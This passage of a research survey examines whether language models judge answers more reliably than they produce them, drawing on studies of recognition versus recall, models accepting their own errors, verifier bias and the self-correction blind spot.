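| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

With revision, the 12B model did almost as well as with true labels. The 1B model gained almost nothing, and three of the four thresholds made it worse. It could hardly solve the puzzles to begin with, and random guessing would get about 7% of them right.

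The 4B model improved by about ten points even though it judged solutions poorly. Given 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, while the 1B model accepted 16 and 15. If a model's verdicts on a right and a wrong solution are independent, then when it accepts only one of them, that one is right 60% of the time for the 4B model and 52% for the 1B model. Over many pairs, 60% is enough to push training in the right direction.

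In a sample of 100 solutions, the 4B model corrected 27 wrong ones and made 12 right ones wrong in one round of revision. Qi and colleagues report that the 1B model spoiled nearly as many solutions as it corrected, especially on harder puzzles.

Self-training mostly made the 4B model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. After three rounds, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. Success within 32 attempts is a weak test here, because random guessing would solve about 60% of the puzzles. On MATH-500, where guessing rarely works, single-attempt accuracy also rose more (from 75.8% to 78.3%) than success within 32 attempts (from 93.8% to 94.0%).

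The best-supported sense of "verifies better" is therefore useful filtering. Results from Song et al. and Qi et al. support it for mathematics and logic puzzles when the model is capable enough. Results from Jiang et al. only weakly support the idea that models choose well among their own answers, since the strongest models of 2024 gained just a point or two. The theorem supports higher accuracy in classifying statements, but only for a rule based on the model's probabilities and tested on random errors.

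## Recognising facts compared with recalling them

A model has to rely on what it learned in training both to give the year of a battle and to judge whether that year is right. It can't find a wrong year by calculating, as it could find a mistake in a Sudoku grid.

This suggests that judging facts has no advantage over recalling them, which fits the near-zero gap that Song and colleagues measured on factual questions. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped less on questions about general and scientific knowledge than on mathematics and logic puzzles, although self-verification helped only slightly on every kind of task. But people often recognise a name they can't recall, and language models might too.

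### Three kinds of gap

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) divide the cases where judging an output seems easier than producing one into three kinds. In a factual gap, a model is better at confirming that Paris is the capital of France than at naming the capital. In a computational gap, checking takes less work than solving, as with Sudoku. In an aesthetic gap, a model prefers writing that is better than anything it could write itself.

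Factual gaps are the easiest to study because a factual answer is right or wrong, while the quality of a poem is hard to measure objectively. Researchers can also trace a fact to particular training sentences, whereas skill at puzzles seems to come from many scattered examples.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that facts are easier to recognise than to recall because a verdict is a choice between two words, while an answer is a sequence of tokens that can go wrong at each step. A verdict is also easier to get right by luck, so a fair comparison has to allow for guessing.

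### Teaching models invented facts

Nobody outside the companies that build the models knows how often a real fact appears in the training data, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias). One of them is that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and fine-tuned Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 on these sentences, each in a small version (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion).

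The researchers trained the models only on these sentences, never on questions. After each pass through the data, they asked for the cure, asked whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and tested whether the model would reject a false statement. They asked for each verdict as both "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?", so a model that always said yes would score 50%.

The false statements paired an invented cure with a real disease, such as malaria. A model could reject these based on what it had already learned about malaria. The test doesn't show whether it would also reject a second invented drug for the invented disease. Davidson and colleagues avoided that question because it has no definite answer.

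All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At some points in training, their verdicts were accurate well above chance, but they could supply almost none of the answers. Recall usually caught up with more training, and sooner in the larger models, but the small Phi-4 still had a gap at the end. The gap was not visible in the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. The loss could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

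Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy, especially in the larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts.

In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote all the training sentences for a fact with a new answer and continued training the models on those. The models switched to the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences included no statement that the old answer was wrong, and real updates often don't either. For example, a report that a company has a new chief executive may not mention the previous one.

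Accepting both answers isn't always a mistake, though, because a disease can have two cures, and one of the training sentences about Hoibalbali calls it "a cure". A stricter test would use facts that allow only one answer.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control what commercial models had trained on, so they used real events that differ in how much people write about them. For each year from 2002 to 2024, they sampled 100 closing values of the S&P 500 share index, 50 NBA basketball scores and 40 sets of winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. They made false versions by changing index values by up to 2% and scores by 1 to 10 points, and by replacing two of the five main lottery numbers.

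They report the same order as with the invented facts. For old or obscure events, the models could neither recall nor recognise the answer. For events with more coverage, they could recognise it but not recall it, and with still more coverage they could do both. The models never fully reached that last stage on lottery numbers.

The table gives the averages over the three sets, with the models on a low reasoning setting. The last column adds the two verification rates and subtracts 100, which removes the effect of guessing:

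| Model | Recalled the answer | Accepted the true answer | Rejected the false answer | Recognised, allowing for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 25% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | −22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 34% |

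To see why this works, suppose a model knows 45% of the facts and guesses on the rest, accepting a share $g$ of both the true and the false statements about them. Overall, it accepts $0.45 + 0.55g$ of the true statements and rejects $0.45 + 0.55(1-g)$ of the false ones. These add up to 1.45 for any value of $g$, so subtracting 1 gives the share of facts the model knows.

For five of the six models, the last column is within five points of recall, so on average these figures are no evidence that the models recognised facts they couldn't recall. Davidson and colleagues report a gap of 28 points for GPT 5.4 because they subtract its recall from 73%, the average of its two verification rates. Their definitions include a correction for guessing, but they don't apply it here. The omission also weakens their finding that the gap is wider in smaller models, since recall can fall to zero while guessing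 alone gets about half of the verdicts right.

An average can hide a gap between recognition and recall that exists for only some events. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled 50% of the scores, accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. After correcting for guessing, it recognised 68%, which is 18 points more than it recalled. Davidson and colleagues picked this period as an illustration, so it may not be typical. Partial knowledge could also explain some of the difference, because a model that remembers only who won can reject a false score that has the other team winning.

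The experiments with invented facts are better evidence that recognition comes before recall, because models that could recall almost none of the facts still gave correct verdicts much more often than guessing would explain.

### Biases in the verdicts

GPT 5.4 was more likely to accept a true answer than to reject a false one, and raising its reasoning setting from low to medium widened the gap. At medium, it accepted 90% of true answers but rejected only 61% of false ones, while GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91% and rejected 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no such bias at either setting. Recall hardly changed for any of the models.

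The models also made some of the same mistakes on share prices, where both families were more than 90% accurate. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false price in 3.0% of cases, about 3.3 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap may come from the test, since a false price very close to the true one is hard for any model to reject. Even so, a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models' errors were independent.

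The Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, gives a stricter test of whether models accept outdated answers, because only one song holds each position in a given week. Davidson and colleagues replaced the right song either with a random one from the top ten or with one that had held the same position up to five weeks earlier or later. The odds that a model rejected the false answer were roughly 40% lower for songs from nearby weeks than for random ones. The effect was strongest for songs one week away and faded by five weeks. GPT 5.4 confused the target week more with earlier weeks than with later ones, as one would expect if old answers persist. For Gemini 3 Flash, the effect was about equal in both directions, so it may simply date songs imprecisely.

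### Stored facts that models can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found separate evidence in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that recall and recognition differ. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text leading up to that fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. By this test, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When asked about the facts in several ways without that text, and without reasoning first, these models failed to reliably recall 26% to 34% of them.

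Recall was harder when the question reversed the order in the source. If an article says the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, it is easier to name the club when given the band than the reverse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. In multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than those in the original order for any of the 13 models. This suggests the models had learned the connection in both directions, although the wrong options for reverse questions may also have been easier to rule out.

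Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning let models trained to reason recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly. Davidson and colleagues found no such improvement, but they compared low with medium reasoning, while Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with none, so the first few steps may bring most of the benefit. The studies also tested different kinds of facts, and most people would find it easier to work their way back to a band's name than to a share price.

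### False answers from the experimenter and from the model

In all these tests, the false answers came from the researchers. Davidson and colleagues' main formula describes a user who proposes an answer, which is false with probability $\alpha$:

$$U_V = (1-\alpha)\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{true answer}) + \alpha\,P(\text{reject} \mid \text{false answer})$$

This is the share of verdicts that are right. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it is the average of the two verification rates.

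They give a separate formula for a model that judges its own answers. It has the same form, but $\alpha$ is now the model's own error rate, and the false answers are the ones the model generates. A model may reject basketball scores that a researcher altered at random at a very different rate from false scores to which it assigned a high probability.

The rates for NBA games show how much it matters whether a model rejects its own wrong answers. GPT 5.4 recalled half of the scores. If it accepted 80% of its own right answers and rejected 88% of its own wrong ones, 87% of the answers it accepted would be right. If it rejected only 30% of its own wrong answers, 53% would be right, barely more than the 50% without any checking. Davidson and colleagues don't measure how often models reject their own wrong answers, and they leave methods that filter a model's own answers for separate study.

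They also propose measuring the benefit of self-verification as the accuracy of the verdicts minus the accuracy of the answers. As with the guessed birthdays, a model that is usually wrong would score well on this measure by rejecting every answer, without improving any of them.

### How both results can hold

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions. Davidson and colleagues think this is because the models had seen those facts often enough to both recall and recognise them. But the largest model in that test was only about 41% accurate, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation unless the model knew each fact either thoroughly or not at all. It seems more likely that the gap was small because the false answers the models judged were ones they had generated themselves.

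*Inside-Out* gives an example of a model that recognises the right answer but can't filter out its own wrong one. The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. The correct answer is "Volvo Buses", but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a likelihood of 0.76. It never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When the researchers supplied that answer, its P(True) was 0.98, but P(True) was also 0.94 for "BMW" and 0.98 for "BMW Group". It was close to zero for "Stellantis", which the model hardly ever generates. A test using only "Volvo Buses" and "Stellantis" would therefore make the model look like an excellent judge, even though it would accept the wrong answer it usually gives.

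The same study measured how often the right answer is missing from a model's own attempts. It tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Taking the most probable token at each step gave the right answer 21.2% of the time. Sampling 1,000 answers and choosing the best with a probe of the model's hidden states raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to the samples wherever it was missing, the probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time.

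Most of that improvement therefore depended on someone else supplying the answer. The probe's choices don't show how well the model's own verdicts would work, but no filter can select a right answer that the model never generates, even if the model would recognise it when a user or a search engine suggested it.

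## Why models accept their own false answers

Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to a false answer and 20% to the true one. It samples answers at those rates and accepts each with the probability it assigned to that answer. It samples and accepts the false answer in 64% of attempts (0.8 × 0.8) and the true one in only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). True answers therefore fall from 20% of what it samples to 5.9% of what it accepts. If the 80% answer were true instead, the same filter would raise the share of true answers from 80% to 94.1%.

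If the answer the model believes with 80% confidence is right on four questions out of five, the model is perfectly calibrated, and filtering raises its accuracy from 68% to 76.5%. But misconceptions cause 80% of the wrong answers that remain, up from half before filtering, and average accuracy doesn't show this change.

Training the model on the answers it accepts makes this worse. If its beliefs shift to match those answers, then after a second round of filtering only 0.4% of the remaining answers are true on questions where the model has a misconception, while overall accuracy rises to 79.8%. Overall accuracy can never pass 80%, the score the model would get by always giving its most likely answer. A majority vote would find that answer without any judging.

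A self-check fails to filter out false answers when a model judges them with exactly the beliefs it used to produce them. Real models aren't that consistent between answering and judging, so how much a self-check helps depends on how often they make the same errors in both.

### The same model, its family and other families

Lu and colleagues tested how the relation between solver and verifier affects verification, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their main comparison covers 21 post-trained models from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models in other families. The nine benchmarks covered logical formulas, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, school mathematics, competition mathematics, common sense, graduate-level science and two groups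 of exam subjects from MMLU.

Models that solved more problems also gave more accurate verdicts. But they accepted a larger share of wrong answers when judging their own answers or those of models in the same family, and a slightly smaller share when judging other families' answers. Verifier gain was largest across families and smallest in self-verification, where it didn't grow with the model's ability. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers.

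Lu and colleagues conclude that verifiers are biased towards solutions that resemble their own. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that better solvers make errors that are harder to detect. When a 32B model judges its own wrong answers, they all come from problems that a 32B model failed to solve, whereas the wrong answers it judges from other families include those of much smaller models. Its false positive rate could therefore be higher on its own answers without any bias. Iyengar similarly found that wrong programs from more capable generators pass more often.

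The researchers also measured resemblance directly. They used software to convert each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the similarity of two models' lists over all problems. The more alike the solver and the verifier were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. For pairs from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. Another measure of resemblance, based on the probability the verifier assigns to the solver's text, showed the same pattern. Difficulty could also contribute to these results, because two strong models will resemble each other by both being right most of the time, and the errors that strong solvers still make are hard to spot.

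Lu and colleagues found that reasoning post-training made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, whose accuracy at solving problems had risen by an average of 8.2% and 35.4%, respectively. The post-trained models also accepted more of their own right answers, but the gain from verifying their own answers fell. The gain from verifying other model families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

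Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gain little because they have already checked their work. They searched the solutions for 17 phrases such as "let me check" and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The list includes "wait" and "that's not", which don't always signal a real check. The explanation is also incomplete, because Qwen2.5 hardly ever wrote these phrases, yet post-training still made it accept more of its own wrong answers.

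Gains were also larger on mathematics and logic puzzles than on knowledge questions. Matrix multiplication wasn't among the tasks with large gains, although it is pure calculation. Lu and colleagues point out that it has no short check like the one for Sudoku, so the verifier more or less has to redo the multiplication. This suggests that having a short check matters more than whether the task involves facts or reasoning.

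### Own errors and hard errors

A better test of whether models favour their own errors has several verifiers judge the same wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. The researchers then estimated how lenient each verifier was in general, how easily each generator's errors passed, and what changed when a model judged its own errors.

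All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors from other models. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high, depending on the model. If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' errors, it would accept 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end. A strong model's errors may be hard to detect, but that can't explain the difference because the analysis already accounts for it.

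Much of the problem was a general tendency to accept answers, whether right or wrong. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, and in 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, the share of wrong answers they accepted was larger than the share of right answers they rejected. These rates are probably high for language models as a whole, since five of the models had false acceptance rates 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images than on medical ones.

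Models often repeat a wrong answer even when they can't see it and have to solve the problem again. When Jin and colleagues tried this with answers known to be wrong, the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. Some of these repeats could be chance, if a question has only a few possible answers. Still, the models mostly weren't copying the mistake from the text, since they made it again without seeing it.

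A narrower question worked better. If the fresh answer differs from the one the model accepted, the model writes a question about the image that would decide between them. For example, if one answer puts an abnormality on the left and the other puts it on the right, the question would ask which side it is on. The model answers this question without seeing either candidate answer, and a fixed rule uses the response to decide whether the accepted answer stands. This withdrew 23.9% of the false acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. Going by the counts that Jin and colleagues report, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell only from about 57% to about 54%.

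False acceptances also persist when a model uses its own verdicts as feedback. After five rounds of answering and checking, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers were still wrong and had been accepted, depending on the dataset. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them.

### Wrong answers that a model repeats

Many methods for detecting errors assume that a model gives varied answers when it doesn't know. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that don't fit this assumption. They took a model's most probable answer to a question and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples matched it in meaning, they called it a self-consistent error.

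One study counted self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is sampled. It tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common as in smaller models, or slightly more common. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes that larger models make.

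Next, they tested how well various scores separate each kind of error from correct answers, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy, one of the scores, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models and the two sets of questions. The researchers had trained the probes on the other set of questions:

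| Score | Self-consistent errors | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe of the model's hidden states | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus a probe of another model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy drops from one of the best scores to worse than guessing. This is almost inevitable, because an error that the model repeats every time gets the best possible consistency score, which a correct answer can at most match. P(True) does better, so asking the model about its answer reveals some doubt that sampling misses. When asked, real models are less likely to reaffirm their errors than the model in the opening example. But P(True) has an AUROC of only 0.66, so it still ranks many of these errors above correct answers.

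A model can repeat the same wrong answer in every sample even when it has another answer available. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 makes the model's most likely answer even more likely. For example, if a model has two possible one-token answers and gives the wrong one 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, it gives that answer 98.8% of the time at 0.5. The probability that all 15 samples agree is then 0.83, compared with about 0.2 at a temperature of 1. Tan and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but they mention common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training as possibilities.

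### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Models sometimes make confident errors on questions they answer correctly when asked slightly differently. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for these errors in Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They treated an answer as known if the model gave it in all six attempts. Then they asked the question again after an unusual introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students take a hard test, and the weaker one only has to pass.

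When the model now gave a wrong answer, the study measured its certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the study used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the confident side of the threshold. Instruction tuning made this worse. With the child's introduction, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5. In the tuned version, about a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability above 0.9.

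The confident errors recurred across introductions more often than chance would predict. For Llama on trivia, 27% of the confident errors made under either introduction occurred under both, while random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4%. Methods that withhold uncertain answers missed many of the confident errors, whether they measured uncertainty by token probabilities, the entropy of the model's outputs or agreement between samples, which missed the most.

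The model may have given false answers because it was playing the weak student. *HACK*, a follow-up by an overlapping group (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), included ordinary instructions to be accurate. When instructed to be truthful, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear, which is correct, to the Arctic fox. With such prompts, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 5% of the trivia questions they "knew" and 7% to 12% of a set of real search queries.

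*HACK* also tested whether the models had the knowledge by pushing their hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers, which can bring out a fact only if the model has stored it. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% on questions the model had failed in all six attempts. The difference supports the distinction between errors made despite knowing the answer and errors made from not knowing it, though most errors of both kinds remained.

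Neither study asked a model to judge its wrong answers, so they show which scores computed during generation fail, not that a self-check would fail too. Two findings give some reason to hope that a self-check would catch some of these errors. In *HACK*, two kinds of prompt given to the same model shared only 29% to 47% of them, so many disappear when the wording changes, and asking a model to judge an answer also changes the wording. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* found that in instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 16% to 47% of false answers occurred while the model was giving substantial probability to the correct one, and this share rose with model size.

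### Four causes and how to tell them apart

A model may accept its false answer because it has learned a falsehood and relies on it both to answer and to judge the answer. This is a shared misconception, as in the opening example.

A model may also accept its own false answer because of how that answer was selected, since a model's own errors are the ones it found most plausible. Suppose the model in the opening example spreads its 80% belief in false answers over nine of them, with 60% on one and 2.5% on each of the others. Judging by the same beliefs in both cases, it accepts a false answer 8.9% of the time if a researcher picks one of the nine at random, and 45.6% of the time if the model samples it.

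In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model verified wrong answers that it hadn't written, and it was less likely to detect the more plausible ones. It changed the answer in 75% of trials with hard false answers, 93% with easy ones and 99% with unrelated ones.

In longer work, the model may repeat a faulty step. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving research-level theorems, reports that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even when it checked them in a separate call. The paper attributes this to the verifier sharing the prover's habits of reasoning. It gives no error rates, but its observation comes from work with leading developers' coding agents, while most of the measurements above come from small open models.

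Finally, the model may be biased towards judging answers correct. The clearest sign is that some verifiers approve answers with no content. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in reinforcement learning, reports that answers consisting only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised average false positive rates to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only 14.6% for GPT-4o. A shared misconception or a repeated faulty step can't explain these approvals, because the answers contain no reasoning. However, such verifiers often compare an answer with a reference, so the rates may not apply to self-checks. One specialised mathematics verifier leaned the other way, accepting 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2% of right ones.

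*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* measures this lean towards "yes" separately from the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. When the model judged its own answers, its $d'$, which measures that ability, was 1.78. Its $c$, which gives the position of the threshold, was −1.14, where 0 is neutral and negative values favour "yes". Assuming normal distributions, these values correspond to accepting about 98% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. With the same $d'$ and a neutral threshold, it would accept 81% and 19%, so a large share of the false acceptances came from the threshold. The lean varied with which answers the model was judging.

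Three experiments would help to distinguish the causes:

| Cause | Ask the question again in other words | Have the model judge a random wrong answer | Have a different model judge the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception | The same wrong answer returns | It usually rejects it | Helps unless that model learned the same falsehood |
| Selection of the most plausible error | The wrong answer often changes | It usually rejects it | Helps if that model finds other errors plausible |
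| Repeated faulty step | The error returns if the solution takes the same route | It catches errors in other steps | Helps if that model takes another route |
| Lean towards "correct" | No clear prediction | It often accepts it | Helps only if that model is stricter |

Existing studies don't fully meet this standard. Tan and colleagues repeated each question in the same words, so they can't distinguish a misconception from an error that depends on the prompt. The errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* aren't misconceptions, because the model answers correctly under another prompt, but the study doesn't show how the model would judge them. Jin and colleagues separate leniency from a model's tendency to accept its own errors, but their results don't show whether that tendency comes from false beliefs, selection or repeated misreadings of the image. In practice, several of these causes probably act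 on the same answer.

### How much a different verifier removes

If a model leans towards judging answers "correct", a developer who has P(True) can raise the threshold for acceptance. This is cheaper than adding another model, but it also rejects more right answers. For the other causes, a second model helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's.

Small open models seem to make different errors from one another. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer every time. *HACK* compared pairs of models on questions that both knew the answers to and found that their errors had an overlap of only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical sets. Neither figure accounts for the overlap expected by chance, and the 9.6% may be low partly because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and makes fewer errors.

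A verifier's strength may matter more than whether it comes from a different model family. Tan and colleagues trained probes to detect the repeated errors of Qwen2.5-7B on science questions. Probes that read only the model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3B model raised this to 0.836 if it came from the same family and 0.845 if it came from another, while adding a model of about 70B raised it to 0.869 or 0.879. Using the larger model improved AUROC about three times as much as switching families. These probes learned from graded answers, so the second model's own verdicts might help less.

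Independent judges are harder to find among leading models. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine frontier models used as judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. If the number comes from the usual formula for equally correlated votes, the average correlation between their errors is about 0.44. This is compatible with the low overlap among small models, because two judges can both wrongly accept an answer that neither would have written. Models that learned from much the same text may also share its misconceptions, in which case a whole panel of them would accept the same false answers.

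## Whether it matters that the answer is the model's own

A model may miss an error in its own answer because it doesn't know enough to recognize it. Or it may have the knowledge but fail to apply it to its own text, in which case it would catch the same error in someone else's. In the first case, the model needs more training or a different verifier. In the second, presenting the answer differently might be enough.

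### The same words in two places

A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with markers showing where each turn begins. A researcher can put any words in the user's turn or the model's own, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. The model replies to the claim if it is in the user's turn, but continues as though it had written the claim if it is in its own turn. If a model corrects the error only when it is in the user's turn, missing knowledge can't explain the failure to correct it in the model's own turn.

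Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran this test on 14 open models, none of them in a reasoning mode. The three datasets were 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder mathematics solutions with real mistakes by language models. If $A_{\text{own}}$ and $A_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after seeing the error in each place, then

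$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

On the school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of the errors in the user's turn and 1.9% of those in its own, a blind spot of 97%. On the harder problems, it recovered from 18.1% and 2.0%, a blind spot of 89%. Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when a model corrects few errors in either place.

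The average blind spot over models and datasets was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two commercial models that Tsui also tested, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

The two conditions differ in more than who seems to have written the text. A user's message calls for a reply, while a model that has just finished an answer can stop, and nobody has asked it to check. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the role from the position in the conversation, and makes claims only about conversational role, not authorship. A model may also leave an error uncorrected when unprompted without having judged the answer to be correct.

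Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Average accuracy on the trivial questions rose from 49.9% to 95.7%, higher than the 91.0% for errors in the user's turn. On school mathematics it rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, compared with 88.1% for errors in the user's turn. Many of the failures therefore happened because the model never started to check. But "Wait" also hints that something is wrong, and every test case in this benchmark contains an error, so the result doesn't show how often the same hint would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

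### Where the difference comes from

Tsui's explanation is that ordinary post-training data contains few corrections. In five common datasets of instructions and preferences, the median example had none of the words that often begin a correction, such as "wait", "but" and "hold on". In two large collections of reasoning models' output, the medians were 30 and 170. These appear to be counts per example, so the difference is partly due to reasoning traces being much longer.

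Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, over 98% of them about subjects other than mathematics, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer before and after:

| Dataset | User's turn, before | User's turn, after | Own turn, before | Own turn, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% |
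| School mathematics | 65.2% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 36.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% |

The model got much better at correcting errors in its own turn. On two of the datasets, it also got worse at correcting errors in the user's turn, so part of the drop in the blind spot was not an improvement. If its accuracy at correcting errors in the user's turn had stayed at 65.2% on school mathematics, the blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%. Reasoning models, which often check their work unprompted, had small or even negative blind spots.

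Tsui also looked for the difference inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The study compared each model's hidden state at the last token of the error when the error was in the model's own turn and when it was in the user's. Subtracting the average difference makes the model's internal state for its own error more like its state for a user's error. On school mathematics, this raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 31.4% and Qwen's from 19.0% to 60.8%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size gave 2.8% and 19.2%.

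So the role affects whether these two models correct an error, although neither became as accurate as it was on errors in the user's turn. "Wait" hardly moves the hidden state along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to derive the blind spot from the way errors spread through a model. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the hidden state. A matrix $J_t$ describes how step $t$ passes the disturbance on, and multiplying the matrices for all $T$ steps gives the overall effect:

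$$F_T = J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_2\,J_1$$

The spectral radius $\rho(F_T)$ is the size of the largest eigenvalue of this product. If it is below 1, a disturbance dies out when the product is applied repeatedly. By the central theorem, a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho(F_T) \ge 1$.

The proof's assumptions don't fit the models or the experiment. The equations describe a single hidden state that carries over from each token to the next. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, that kind of update runs from layer to layer, and attention gives later tokens access to earlier ones. The proof also treats an error from the user as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance to the hidden state. In Tsui's test both are fixed text, so the proof assumes the difference it is supposed to explain.

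According to a second theorem, a word such as "Wait" triggers correction if its effect $\kappa$ is greater than $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. In the proof, Petrova and Vejsiu first derive that $\kappa$ must be smaller than this, then reverse the inequality without a valid reason. The threshold is also zero or negative whenever $\rho \ge 1$, so it is uninformative for models that have a blind spot. To reproduce Tsui's result for "Wait", they use $\rho = 0.95$, but under their first theorem there is no blind spot at that value.

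Their experiments don't support the theory either. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% across four language models, but their figures for the individual models (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average 35.7%.

### Errors the models made themselves

None of the errors behind Tsui's 64.5% was chosen because the model under test had made it. Tsui did this deliberately, to find out whether models use knowledge they have. Testing whether moving a model's answers to the user's turn would expose its mistakes requires mistakes the model really makes.

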